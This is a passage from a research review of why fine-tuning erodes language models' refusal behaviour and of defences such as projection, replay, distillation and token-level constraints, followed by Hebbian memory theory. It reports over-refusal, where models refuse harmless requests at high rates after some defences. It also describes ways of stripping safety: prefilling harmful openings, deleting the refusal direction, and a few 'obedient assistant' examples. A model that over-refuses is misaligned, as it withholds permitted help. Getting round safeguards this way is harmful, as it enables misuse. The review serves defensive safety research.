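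Strict projection alone raised the final safety score to 79.6, but it lowered the average score on the new subjects from 62.7 to 58.3. The full method relaxes the projection in layers that matter less for safety, penalises changes in the model's output on safety examples, and runs a short refresher on those examples if the refusal rate drops by more than 5 per cent. It scored 85.2 for safety and 61.4 on the new subjects.

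These are the results for all the methods that Guo and colleagues compared after medicine, law and programming:

| Method | How it works | Safety score | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | The original chat model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain LoRA | No protection | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| O-LoRA | Trains each subject in separate directions | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to important weights | 52.1 | 59.4 |
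| Vaccine | Makes the model more resistant to disturbance beforehand | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| SafeLoRA | Projects the finished update | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| Safety data mixed in | Adds 10 per cent safety examples | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | Removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with safety | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | Projection, output penalty and refreshers | 85.2 | 61.4 |

SafeAnchor's score fell to 81.6 over five subjects, a loss of just under two points per subject. At that rate, the score would be about 52 after twenty updates.

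*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses projection in repeated rounds of training on human preferences, shrinking the part of each new update that overlaps with earlier updates. SafeAnchor instead looks for the directions to which safety is sensitive, which is closer to how the curvature term describes damage.

Guo and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, so their comparison can't show whether projection makes models refuse too much. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results for SafeLoRA suggest that projection can have this effect. SafeLoRA compares a chat model's weights with its weights before chat and safety training, and treats the difference as the direction of safety. After fine-tuning, it projects the update onto that direction if the two are too dissimilar. Over three of the task orders, SafeLoRA cut Llama-3's attack success rate from 38.3 to 20.3 per cent, but refusals of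 the harmless questions rose from 11.1 to 43.7 per cent. With the same settings, Mistral's attack success rate rose slightly, from 69.6 to 72.4 per cent. A stricter threshold lowered Mistral's rate to 50.4 per cent in the one order they tried.

### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes safety examples into the data for the new task. The model can learn from them in two ways. It can train on the written answers, such as a refusal to explain how to make a weapon. Or it can train to reproduce the original model's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. Training on the logits is a form of distillation. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado combine the two in one loss:

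L = L_new + β · L_answers + α · (average squared difference from the original logits)

Setting α to zero leaves only the written answers, and setting β to zero leaves only distillation.

Dark experience replay (DER), the version with distillation only, was the most reliable method in *Unforgotten Safety*. After the maths training, it kept the attack success rate at 0.5 per cent, against 66.0 without protection, while the maths score fell from 24.8 to 22.0. After programming, the rate was again 0.5 per cent, and the programming score was 18.9 instead of 20.7. When a tenth of the maths data was harmful, 50 stored safety examples were enough to keep the rate at 3.5 per cent, against 76.7 without protection. With 250 examples in the same test, the model refused 14.4 per cent of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3 per cent without protection.

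A related method, learning without forgetting, stores no safety examples. It trains the model to keep its internal activity on the new task's data close to the safe model's. This held the attack success rate to 2.7 per cent after the maths training, whether the data were clean or one-tenth harmful. The rate rose to 55.6 per cent when a fifth of the data were harmful.

Each of these tests involves only one new task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested replay over their three-task series, and the written answers and distillation separately. They added 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 examples: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The table gives percentages averaged over three task orders.

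| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama-3: attack success | Llama-3: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| New tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| With written answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| With distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| With both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

The written answers made Mistral comply with almost no harmful requests, but its over-refusal rose by 53.4 points. Distillation moved both measures only about five points from their original levels, so Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. Llama-3 rarely complied to begin with, so distillation kept it safe but also preserved its tendency to refuse harmless questions.

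Distillation therefore comes closer to preserving a safety behaviour, while training on written answers teaches a stricter one. Which is better depends on the model. A provider that wants no change between updates would choose distillation for Llama-3, but with Mistral it would first need to fix the original model.

Neither kind of replay interfered much with the new tasks. Mistral's programming score, for example, stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 with every kind of training. A developer who checked only task scores and responses to harmful requests would have missed the rise in over-refusal. In two task orders with Mistral, with both kinds of replay, an equal split between harmful and harmless examples lowered over-refusal by 11 to 15 points but raised the attack success rate by 1 to 6 points.

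Replay looks much weaker in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. They also mixed in about 10 per cent safety data, with written answers, yet recovered less than half of the lost score. One possible reason is that examples of refusal don't teach truthfulness or fairness, which make up two-thirds of the score. The wording of the examples may also matter. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that models learn stock refusals easily but lose them easily under further harmless training, and that natural replies addressing the particular request survive that training better.

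Distillation can also fail to stop slow drift if the model it copies keeps changing. SafeAnchor's output penalty compares each version with the one before it, so small changes can add up over successive rounds. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always used the original model as the reference.

### What happens to the refusal direction

In many chat models, a single direction in the internal activity separates harmful requests from harmless ones and influences refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found this refusal direction by averaging the activity at one middle layer over 112 harmful requests and subtracting the average over 112 harmless ones. They measured how far training had rotated it using the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions.

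In Mistral, distillation hardly moved the direction (cosine 0.976). Training on written refusals and training without protection rotated it further, and by similar amounts (cosines 0.718 and 0.737). Yet the model trained on refusals complied with 1 per cent of harmful requests, while the unprotected model complied with 70 per cent. The amount of rotation therefore can't show whether a model has become safer or less safe.

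They also tested how much refusal depends on the direction by deleting it from the model's activity at every layer. In the original Llama-3, this removed 69 per cent of refusals on 60 harmful requests. It removed 71 per cent after training with distillation, but only 6 per cent after training on written refusals. The model trained on written refusals may have been using several directions, or a different one that is easier to find at another layer. The experiment examined only one layer per model, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

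If refusal were stored in a separate Hebbian module, the module would have to recognise harmful requests from the main model's activity. Unprotected training rotated Mistral's refusal direction and shortened it from 2.89 to 2.08. Measured along the original direction, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to 2.08 × 0.737, or about 1.53, roughly half its original size. In Llama-3, the gap shrank to 78 per cent of its original size. A module tuned to the original direction would therefore receive a weaker signal after only three tasks, even if its own weights had not changed.

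### Could better training settings be enough?

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* argues that much of the reported damage comes from poorly chosen training settings. In its tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on Dolly (a collection of general instructions and answers), searching over learning rates, batch sizes (the number of examples per training step) and related settings cut the attack success rate from 16 per cent to under 5. The model's score for following instructions also rose, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10.

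In the two-weight network, a lower learning rate only delays the damage. In Llama-2, however, a lower rate with more passes through the data cut the attack success rate from 15.6 to 8.6 per cent, while the instruction score stayed similar or improved. A large model has many sets of weights that can perform a new task, and smaller steps may lead to one closer to the original weights.

Averaging the weights during training cut the attack success rate further, to 2.7 per cent, without any safety data. The running average starts at the original weights and moves a fraction of the way towards the newly trained ones at each step. The choice of data also mattered, since training on 15,000 examples from another instruction set, Orca, produced no successful attacks.

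More of the damage remained in other models. Tuning the settings reduced the attack success rate from 63.5 to 13.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 49.0 to 18.3 per cent for Phi-3. Llama-2 still complied with 48.9 per cent of jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise, down from 57.5 per cent before tuning. It also answered fewer harmless requests, 74.8 per cent instead of 80.5.

This is a serious objection to the unprotected results from the two sequential studies. Both used a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ throughout, and neither looked for settings that would preserve safety, so some of the losses they report may have been avoidable. However, the tuned results come from single fine-tunes rather than a series.

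### When the safety score is wrong

A fine-tuned model can also appear unsafe because it has stopped making sense. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on tasks with answers that a program could check. After learning multiple-choice science questions, a small Qwen model often replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used AI judge, classed many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. The measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0 to 48.7 per cent.

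The choice of test can reverse the result. After training on school maths, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Harmful replies generally became more common during the first two passes through the training data and then less common. After five passes, the two largest models were about as safe as at the start, apart from the unreliable scores on tasks with one-word answers.

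Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring task accuracy and the coherence of replies. In their test of SafeLoRA on a set of science problems, the safest version of a small Llama model cut harmful replies from 10.8 to 6.0 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 55.4 to 46.3 per cent.

The two sequential studies measured performance on the new tasks, but neither reports checking whether replies to harmful requests were coherent. This leaves some doubt, particularly about the effect of task order. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found the highest attack success rates when science questions came last, and a model just fine-tuned on exam questions may be the most likely to give replies that an automated judge misclassifies.

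## Is the loss of safety behaviour ordinary forgetting?

Replay and gradient projection treat refusal as an old skill that new training happens to damage. If so, refusal erodes through the same interference that made McCloskey and Cohen's network forget the sums it had learned, and anything that reduces interference should help protect it. The rival view is that refusal is unusually fragile, either because it depends on the first few words of a reply or because models tend to return to how they behaved before safety training. In that case, a sparse Hebbian method might reduce forgetting in general and still fail to protect refusal.

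### The case that refusal is an ordinary skill

The mathematics of interference is the same whether the old behaviour is refusal or addition.

According to the LessWrong post that equates safety erosion with forgetting, two research communities have arrived at similar remedies. Both constrain updates and mix old examples into new training. The post's author predicts that each community's tools will work on the other's problem. The author reports finding no test of this, but *Unforgotten Safety* had already applied EWC, A-GEM and replay to refusal. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also classes the loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning as a form of catastrophic forgetting.

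The post also reports an experiment on a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. The network first learned an ordinary capability and a refusal behaviour, then trained on an unrelated task in three nearly identical runs. The refusal margin is the model's raw score for refusing minus its score for complying. It started at about 10 and shrank smoothly in every run, halving every 40 to 150 steps. Refusal itself failed at step 210 in one run, step 300 in another and step 2,000 in the third.

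The shape of the decline may explain this spread. A margin that halves every 100 steps falls from 10 to 1.25 in 300 steps and then stays close to zero for a long time, so small fluctuations can determine when the model starts to comply.

A monitor of the network's gradients and internal activity had been predicted to raise an alarm before behaviour changed. It did so for refusal, at step 60 in every run. The prediction failed for the ordinary capability, because accuracy had already dropped below 90 per cent between steps 10 and 20.

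This experiment supports the idea that damage can build up inside a model before its behaviour changes. It gives weaker support to the idea that refusal in a chat model is an ordinary skill, because the small network lost its ordinary capability first. Guo, Chen and colleagues found the reverse in language models, although the gap between the loss of safety and the loss of capability depends on how they measured knowledge. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from zero to 59.6 per cent. It also lowered the score on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test from 63.1 to 47.2 per cent, a much larger drop than on science questions alone.

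In a control in the small experiment, the new task used a separate vocabulary. Refusal survived in two of the three runs, though its margin still shrank by about 36 per cent, and the ordinary capability declined as fast as before. Tasks that look unrelated can therefore still interfere, so a sparse method has to separate their internal activity even when they use different words.

### Why unrelated gradients can still do damage

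Fine-tuning on harmless data erodes refusal, but its gradient may not oppose the gradient for safety. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SafeGrad, measured the cosine of the angle between the two. It was 0.02 for harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. A cosine of 0.02 means that the gradients are almost unrelated, so on that basis alone we would expect a small step on harmless data to leave refusal unchanged or improve it very slightly.

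The curvature term removes the contradiction, because it doesn't contain the safety gradient and can be large whatever the cosine is.

It is less certain that curvature is the cause in language models. Yi and colleagues didn't measure curvature, and the curvature score that Springer and colleagues calculated was unreliable for LoRA, the form of fine-tuning that Yi and colleagues used. Springer and colleagues also didn't measure the quantity that, in their theory, steers updates into sensitive directions, because it required too much computation. The LessWrong post suggests testing this more directly by comparing the two gradients only within the directions where the safety loss curves most sharply. If interference is responsible, the gradients should overlap there even when their overall cosine is near zero.

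Direct conflict between gradients can still affect how bad the damage is. In Guo, Chen and colleagues' comparison, low-conflict examples chosen by one method gave attack success rates of 53 to 55 per cent in three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 63 to 83 per cent for random examples. A second method gave a smaller benefit, and in one version of the model its low-conflict examples did more harm than random ones.

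SafeGrad removes part of an update only when the cosine is negative, so the near-zero cosine should leave it little to remove from harmless data. Its gains in the series of medical, legal and programming fine-tunes may therefore come largely from its other component, a distillation loss on safety examples. In a test by Yi and colleagues, where a tenth of the data was harmful and there were only ten safety examples, 4.6 per cent of replies were harmful with distillation, compared with 31.5 per cent with written refusals instead.

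### Refusal in the first few words

Because a language model writes one token at a time, the probability of a harmful answer is

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(rest of the answer, given that opening)

Safety training can make this product small by reducing the first factor alone. Suppose it cuts the probability of a harmful opening to 0.01 but leaves the second factor at 0.9. The model then gives the harmful answer 0.9 per cent of the time. If later training raises the first factor to 0.8, the figure rises to 72 per cent, even though the second factor has not changed.

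Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training works largely by changing the first few tokens of a reply. The version of Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of harmful requests. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent. The safety-trained chat version almost always refused, but when they started its replies with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1 per cent of cases. The two versions' predicted token probabilities also differed far more in the first few tokens than later on.

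*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow in this sense, but *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) qualifies that description. It inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer. The model's internal activity at that marker clearly showed that the answer was harmful, and the signal grew clearer deeper into the answer. The model therefore recognises harm well beyond the first few tokens, even if its habit of refusing doesn't extend that far.

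To find out how much erosion passes through the opening, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models while limiting how far the first five tokens' probabilities could move. Their method multiplies the usual gradient for the token at position t by

w = 2σ(−β · log(p_new / p_old))

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the current and original models give to that token, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical and w is 1, so training proceeds normally. The setting β was 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for tokens after the fifth. Once a token has become 7.4 times as probable as it was originally, w is about 0.04 with the first setting and 0.90 with the second. Training therefore almost stops pushing the opening further but continues to teach the rest of the reply.

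After Llama-2-7B-Chat learned to summarise conversations, its attack success rate was 23.4 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.2 per cent with this limit. Its summaries were almost as good with the limit, scoring 50.1 instead of 51.7. Most of the erosion in this case evidently depended on the first few tokens. After fine-tuning on school maths, which did little damage to safety, the limit only cut the rate from 3.3 to 2.0 per cent, and maths accuracy was 37.4 per cent instead of 41.7.

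Shallow safety training and interference are compatible explanations. Interference explains how an update damages refusal, and shallowness explains why a small change is enough to make refusal fail. Refusal depends most on the opening of a reply, which every fine-tuning example also trains.

This partly helps a sparse Hebbian method, since there may be only a small behaviour to protect. But harmful and harmless requests would need to activate different units when the model chooses its first word, because a difference that appears later in the reply would come too late to protect that behaviour.

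Safety training could also cover more than the start of a reply. Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. After this training, when a reply was started with five harmful tokens, the model produced a harmful answer in 2.8 per cent of cases, down from 42.1. It also lost less safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

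### Do models spring back?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different reason for fragility, called elasticity, which is a model's tendency to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. Pretraining involves vastly more data than safety training.

They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, so the loss on a data set also measures how well the model compresses it. They consider a model that fits a large pretraining set, a smaller safety set and a very small set of new data. As the new set grows, the model's fit to each older set worsens by an amount inversely proportional to that set's size. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the safety set, the fit to the safety set worsens roughly 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining set.

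They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the safety data is the weaker spring and so stretches further under the same force.

Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster, before the decline levelled off. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* attributes this rebound to a force that pulls a model back towards its pretrained state and grows stronger the further safety training has moved it. Ji and colleagues also found that the rebound grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining. If the trend continues, larger models will need more protection.

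Elasticity may not explain erosion by harmless data, for two reasons. First, the theorem describes a model fitted to all three data sets together, but fine-tuning normally uses only the new one. Second, during fine-tuning a weight moves back towards its pretrained value only if the gradient from the new data happens to push it that way. Any reversion must therefore happen through the updates, and a method that kept those updates away from the weights behind refusal could still prevent it.

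The experiments also used unsafe data that directly reversed the safety training. Guo, Chen and colleagues found a different pattern with harmless data. They trained models on either 256 or 10,000 extra safety examples, then fine-tuned them on 100 harmless ones. In all four combinations of two models and two harmless data sets, the model with more safety training ended up safer, which is the opposite of what a simple rebound would produce. For example, after Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on one of the data sets, attacks succeeded 59.6 per cent of the time with 10,000 safety examples and 85.7 per cent with 256.

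If later experiments find that harmless training consistently pulls models back towards their pretrained behaviour, reducing interference would probably only slow the loss of safety behaviour. A provider would still need replay or fresh safety training to restore it.

### Lost or merely unused?

A model can fail at an old task even though it still has the knowledge the task requires. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the new training, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

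To check whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Even when they did this at the end of the new training, accuracy on the test half returned to 96 per cent. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept those facts and lost only the ability to use them. The researchers call this spurious forgetting.

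Zheng and colleagues traced the problem to early changes in the model's lower layers, which process the input first. Freezing those layers, and stopping once the model had learned the new task, raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 per cent. EWC and gradient projection reached about 13 per cent at best, while replay with a fifth of the old data reached 77 per cent.

Refusal can collapse and recover in a similar way. In another of their experiments, ten examples that taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to present itself as an absolutely obedient assistant cut its safety score from 100 per cent to zero. Training on ten refusals then restored it to about 99 per cent. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000.

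They also started the damaged models' replies with an apology, without changing any weights. This cut the attack success rate from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the one with 256. The damaged models can apparently still detect many harmful requests but no longer respond by refusing.

Recall of the invented biographies collapsed quickly and was easy to restore, just as refusal was. This strengthens the case that refusal is an ordinary skill. It also means that much of the loss may lie in the link between knowledge and response, rather than in the knowledge itself.

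A Hebbian module could in principle store such a link, from "harmful request" to "refuse". But it would have to improve on retraining with a few dozen refusals after each update, which takes very little compute. That retraining may make the model refuse harmless requests too, as happened when Mistral was trained on written refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested the recovered models mainly on knowledge and reading rather than over-refusal.

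Researchers also disagree about where the link breaks. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the obedient-assistant training with three lower layers frozen, the model complied with 79.6 per cent of harmful requests. Freezing six reduced this to 1.2 per cent. Guo, Chen and colleagues instead point to the final layer. When they replaced its output in a damaged model with the safe model's, they restored 96.9 per cent of the refusal margin. This is weak evidence about location, because the final layer's output almost directly determines the next token and carries the effects of every earlier layer. A sparse method that protects only one part of the network could therefore protect the wrong part.

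### When the new data teaches harm

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow type of bad behaviour starts to behave badly much more widely. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this with models they had trained to write insecure code. Emergent misalignment differs from erosion because it adds new bad behaviour, so the LessWrong post limits its argument to erosion.

Springer and colleagues argue that the same geometry can explain both. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA on risky financial advice, which raised its harmfulness score from 1.11 to 4.71 out of 5. Three harmless data sets left the score between 1.10 and 1.31. However, they calculated the score only from replies to harmful requests, so it can't distinguish a model that has merely stopped refusing from one that has learned to give harmful advice more generally. Asking the model harmless questions and counting the harmful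 answers would separate the two.

A remedy that only reduces interference might preserve refusals of openly harmful requests but still let the model learn to give reckless advice to someone asking about their savings. The model would learn that advice from the new data, without overwriting anything it had learned before.

Fine-tuning data can also contradict refusal directly, by pairing harmful requests with helpful answers. In that case the gradients do oppose each other, so SafeGrad has a conflicting component to remove. When a quarter of the data was harmful, Yi and colleagues found that the model gave harmful replies to 53.8 per cent of test requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.2 per cent with SafeGrad. Accuracy on the harmless task, judging the sentiment of sentences, stayed at about 94 per cent.

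SafeGrad can reject harmful updates because it compares them with separate safety examples. A basic Hebbian rule makes no such comparison. Harmful requests in the new data would activate many of the same units as the requests the model had learned to refuse, so a sparse code couldn't keep them apart. If training then held the output units at the pattern for "comply", the rule would strengthen the link from those shared units to "comply", just as it had once strengthened their link to "refuse". A provider that accepts customers' data would still have to filter out such examples or add a safety signal that overrides them.

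## How well do sparse Hebbian weights hold a memory in theory?

A linear associative memory is the simplest network that a Hebbian rule can train. It has one matrix of weights, W, which turns an input pattern x into the output Wx. To store an input x_A with its answer y_A, the rule multiplies every output activity by every input activity and adds the results to the matrix, a step written W ← W + y_A x_Aᵀ. Storing a second pair adds y_B x_Bᵀ. If the network then receives x_A again, it responds with

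W x_A = y_A (x_A·x_A) + y_B (x_B·x_A)

The first term is the stored answer, scaled by the strength of the input. The second term is interference, which is the answer to B scaled by how much the two inputs overlap.

In an input layer of 2,000 units, each either on or off, a pattern x_A with 100 units on gives a signal x_A·x_A of 100. A random pattern with 100 units on shares 100 × 100 / 2,000 = 5 of them with x_A on average, so the interference is 5 per cent of the signal. If each pattern has 1,000 units on, two random patterns share 500 on average, and the interference is half the signal.

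A single output unit can represent the model's decision, with +1 for refusing and −1 for complying. Suppose the network stores a refusal for one harmful request and then twenty other pairs, each with the 5 per cent overlap. If the later answers are a random mixture of +1 and −1, they largely cancel out, and the interference is typically about a quarter of the signal. If all twenty are −1, the interference is 20 × 5 = 100, which cancels the refusal. With 1,000 active units, two memories with answer −1 are enough to cancel it.

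Sparse activity guarantees low overlap only between inputs that the network represents as unrelated, and real requests aren't random patterns. A question about the safe dose of a drug probably activates many of the same units as a request for a poison. If each activates 100 units and they share 60, two stored answers to dosage questions outweigh the stored refusal of the poison request.

Patterns that share no units would remove the interference, but a layer of 2,000 units has room for only 20 such patterns of 100 units each. Even if patterns may share units as long as their inner products are zero, there can be no more patterns than units, as Fusi (2021) points out in *Memory capacity of neural network models*.

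Many Hebbian models also reduce overlap by subtracting the average activity first, including the one in Deistler, Sorbaro and colleagues (2018), *Local learning rules to attenuate forgetting in neural networks*. With 5 per cent of units active, an active unit then counts as 0.95 and a silent one as −0.05, and random patterns have an average overlap of zero. Individual pairs still have a positive or negative overlap of about 2 per cent of the signal. That figure is the same with half the units active, so for unrelated inputs the subtraction protects a dense code as much as a sparse one. It barely helps with the poison and dosage questions, whose overlap falls from 60 to 58 per cent. It also changes the weights from silent units, so the updates are no longer sparse.

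### Keeping the weights stable

In the examples so far, something outside the network supplied the output. If the network instead computes the output from its weights, so that y = w·x, the plain Hebbian rule makes the weights grow without limit. A larger weight produces a larger output, which increases the weight further. With a single input fixed at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each repetition multiplies the weight by 1.1, and fifty repetitions multiply it by about 117.

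With many inputs, the weights grow fastest along the strongest pattern of correlation in the data, as Braun (2021) explains in *Lecture 06 Hebbian plasticity 2020*. Common inputs therefore dominate the unit, which is a problem for a response to rare harmful requests. Lecture slides from Texas A&M University show that subtracting the average output doesn't stabilise the weights, which keep growing at a rate set by the variance of the output.

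Oja's rule, which dates from 1982, adds a term that shrinks the weights:

Δw = η(yx − y²w)

The squared length of w moves toward 1 from above or below. According to the Neuro4ML course notes, w converges to the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most.

The shrinking term that provides this stability can also weaken old memories. It doesn't contain x, so it reduces even the weights from silent sending units. Suppose new training uses inputs that share no units with an old memory, and holds the receiving unit at y = 1 with η = 0.1. Each step still multiplies the old weights by 0.9, leaving 12 per cent of their strength after twenty steps. So under Oja's rule, separate inputs protect a memory only while the receiving unit stays silent.

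The BCM rule, named after Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro, uses a moving threshold θ instead:

Δw = η · x · y · (y − θ)

Outputs above the threshold θ strengthen the active connections, and outputs below it weaken them. The threshold follows the recent average of the squared output, y². A very active unit therefore raises its own threshold, which stops runaway growth as long as the threshold moves faster than the weights. Weights from silent sending units don't change.

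A stable Hebbian rule with a moving threshold can cause over-refusal as well as forgetting. If the unit that triggers refusal is quiet for a long time, θ falls towards zero, and even faint activity then strengthens its connections. For example, if training keeps repeating one harmless request that activates the unit at 0.1, the threshold settles near 0.01. This is well below the output, so the connection grows until y reaches 1, where y and y² are equal, and the model learns to refuse the request. Real training data would vary more than this.

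### When every weight has a limit

In the early 1990s, a project led by the physicist Daniel Amit tried to build an associative memory into an electronic chip. New memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the network could store almost nothing. Fusi traces the problem to a simplification in 1980s models, which let weights grow without limit. In those models, every memory keeps its full strength and only the noise from other memories increases, so the number of retrievable memories is proportional to the number of synapses, N.

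Amit and Fusi (1994), in *Learning in Neural Networks with Material Synapses*, analysed synapses with a fixed number of stable states. The simplest kind has two, weak and strong. Each new memory requires one of these states, and the synapse adopts it with probability q, losing all trace of what it stored before. If new memories reach each synapse at random, the share of synapses that still hold an old memory after an average of t new ones per synapse is e^(−qt).

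The noise from other memories grows with √N, so the ratio of signal to noise is roughly q√N · e^(−qt). A memory is lost when this ratio falls to 1, which happens at

t_max ≈ ln(q√N) / q

Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, calculated how long a memory would last in a brain where an event reaches each synapse every five seconds. If synapses always respond (q = 1), a million of them hold a memory for about 30 seconds, and a billion hold it for about a minute. The thousandfold increase only doubles the lifetime because the lifetime depends on the logarithm of the number of synapses, N.

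Slower synapses keep memories for longer but store them more weakly. With a million synapses, a memory lasts longest, about half an hour, when q is about 0.0027. Its initial signal is then only 2.7 times the noise, compared with 1,000 times when q = 1.

Memories also last longer when synapses have more steps between their weakest and strongest states. According to Fusi, he and Larry Abbott found in 2007 that m steps lengthen a memory's lifetime by a factor of at most m², although the lifetime still grows only with the logarithm of N. Biological synapses have perhaps 26 distinguishable strengths. A language model's weights have far more, so hard limits on their values should matter less.

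However, deliberate decay has much the same effect as a limit. The Hebbian memory that researchers attached to frozen language models multiplies its contents by a factor γ at every update. If γ were 0.95, only 36 per cent of a stored refusal would remain after twenty updates, even if none of those updates involved refusal.

### What sparse activity adds

If a share f of the units is active on each side, a memory changes only about f² of the synapses. Ben Dayan Rubin and Fusi (2007), in *Long memory lifetimes require complex synapses and limited sparseness*, give the consequences for an output unit with C incoming connections. Its initial ratio of signal to noise is roughly fq√C, and the signal fades as e^(−qf²t), where t is now the number of later memories. The lifetime is therefore about

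t_max ≈ ln(fq√C) / (qf²)

For a unit with 10,000 connections and q = 1, this gives:

| Share of units active | Initial signal-to-noise ratio | Later memories before the first is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 16 |
| 5% | 5 | 640 |
| 2% | 2 | 1,700 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 |

The formula leaves out constant factors, so these figures are useful mainly for comparing codes. Cutting activity from 50 to 5 per cent extends the lifetime about fortyfold. At 1 per cent, the memory is only about as strong as the noise even when the network first stores it. Ben Dayan Rubin and Fusi put the sparsest workable code at 0.7 to 2 per cent activity for a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses.

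A sparser code also tolerates less change in the input. Fusi explains that the smallest overlap with the stored pattern that still triggers the right response is inversely proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio. A small fragment of the pattern is enough at a ratio of 50, but roughly half must be intact at a ratio of 2. If a module stores refusals while fine-tuning changes the rest of the model, the pattern that a harmful request produces will drift, and the sparse code that best preserves the weights may be the first to stop recognising the request.

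*Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime* (Auer, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of sparse inputs from those of sparse outputs. The network has 1,000 input and 1,000 output units, joined by connections that are either on or off. When a pair of patterns arrives, the Hebbian rule turns on connections between active units with some probability. A balancing rule then turns off the same number of connections from silent inputs to those active outputs.

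The network held the most memories when a small share of its inputs was active, but its capacity collapsed when even fewer were active. Reducing the share of active outputs helped throughout the range studied. Each output unit then takes part in fewer later memories, so its connections change less often, because only connections to active output units change.

With 2.5 per cent of units active on both sides, the best probability of turning on a connection was 0.6. When the probability was below about 0.25, the network couldn't retrieve a memory even immediately after storing it. At 0.6, their formula implies that 68 per cent of a memory's connections are on just after learning, compared with 20 per cent of connections in general. Each later memory that uses the same output unit removes 7.5 per cent of the remaining excess over that 20 per cent. After twenty such uses, 30 per cent of the memory's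 connections are on, which is close to the background level. If later memories never use that output unit, its connections don't fade at all.

### Synapses with several timescales

Fast synapses store strong memories that fade quickly, and slow synapses store faint ones that last. The cascade model of Fusi, Drew and Abbott combines the two in a single synapse. The synapse has only two strengths, but each strength has a series of hidden levels. At the top level, an opposing event always switches the synapse to the other strength. The probability of switching halves with each level down.

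If a strong synapse receives another strengthening event, it may move down a level. Its strength stays the same, but it becomes harder to weaken. When a weakening event succeeds, the synapse moves to the top level of the weak side, where it is easy to change again.

A population of such synapses changes at many different speeds, so its memories fade as a power of time instead of exponentially. In Fusi and colleagues' simulations, the signal fell as t^(−3/4). At one event every five seconds, a million synapses would hold a memory for about 14 hours and a billion for almost 60 days. In Fusi's later review, the lifetime grows more slowly, as the square root of the number of synapses. That would reduce the figure for a million synapses to about an hour and a half, which is still far longer than 30 seconds.

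Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, improved on this with a synapse that works like a row of connected beakers. The level of liquid in the first beaker is the weight, which learning raises or lowers. Each successive beaker is larger, and the tubes between them get narrower. A change spreads slowly into the large beakers, which later push the first beaker's level back towards their own. A memory fades as 1/√t, and its lifetime grows almost in proportion to N.

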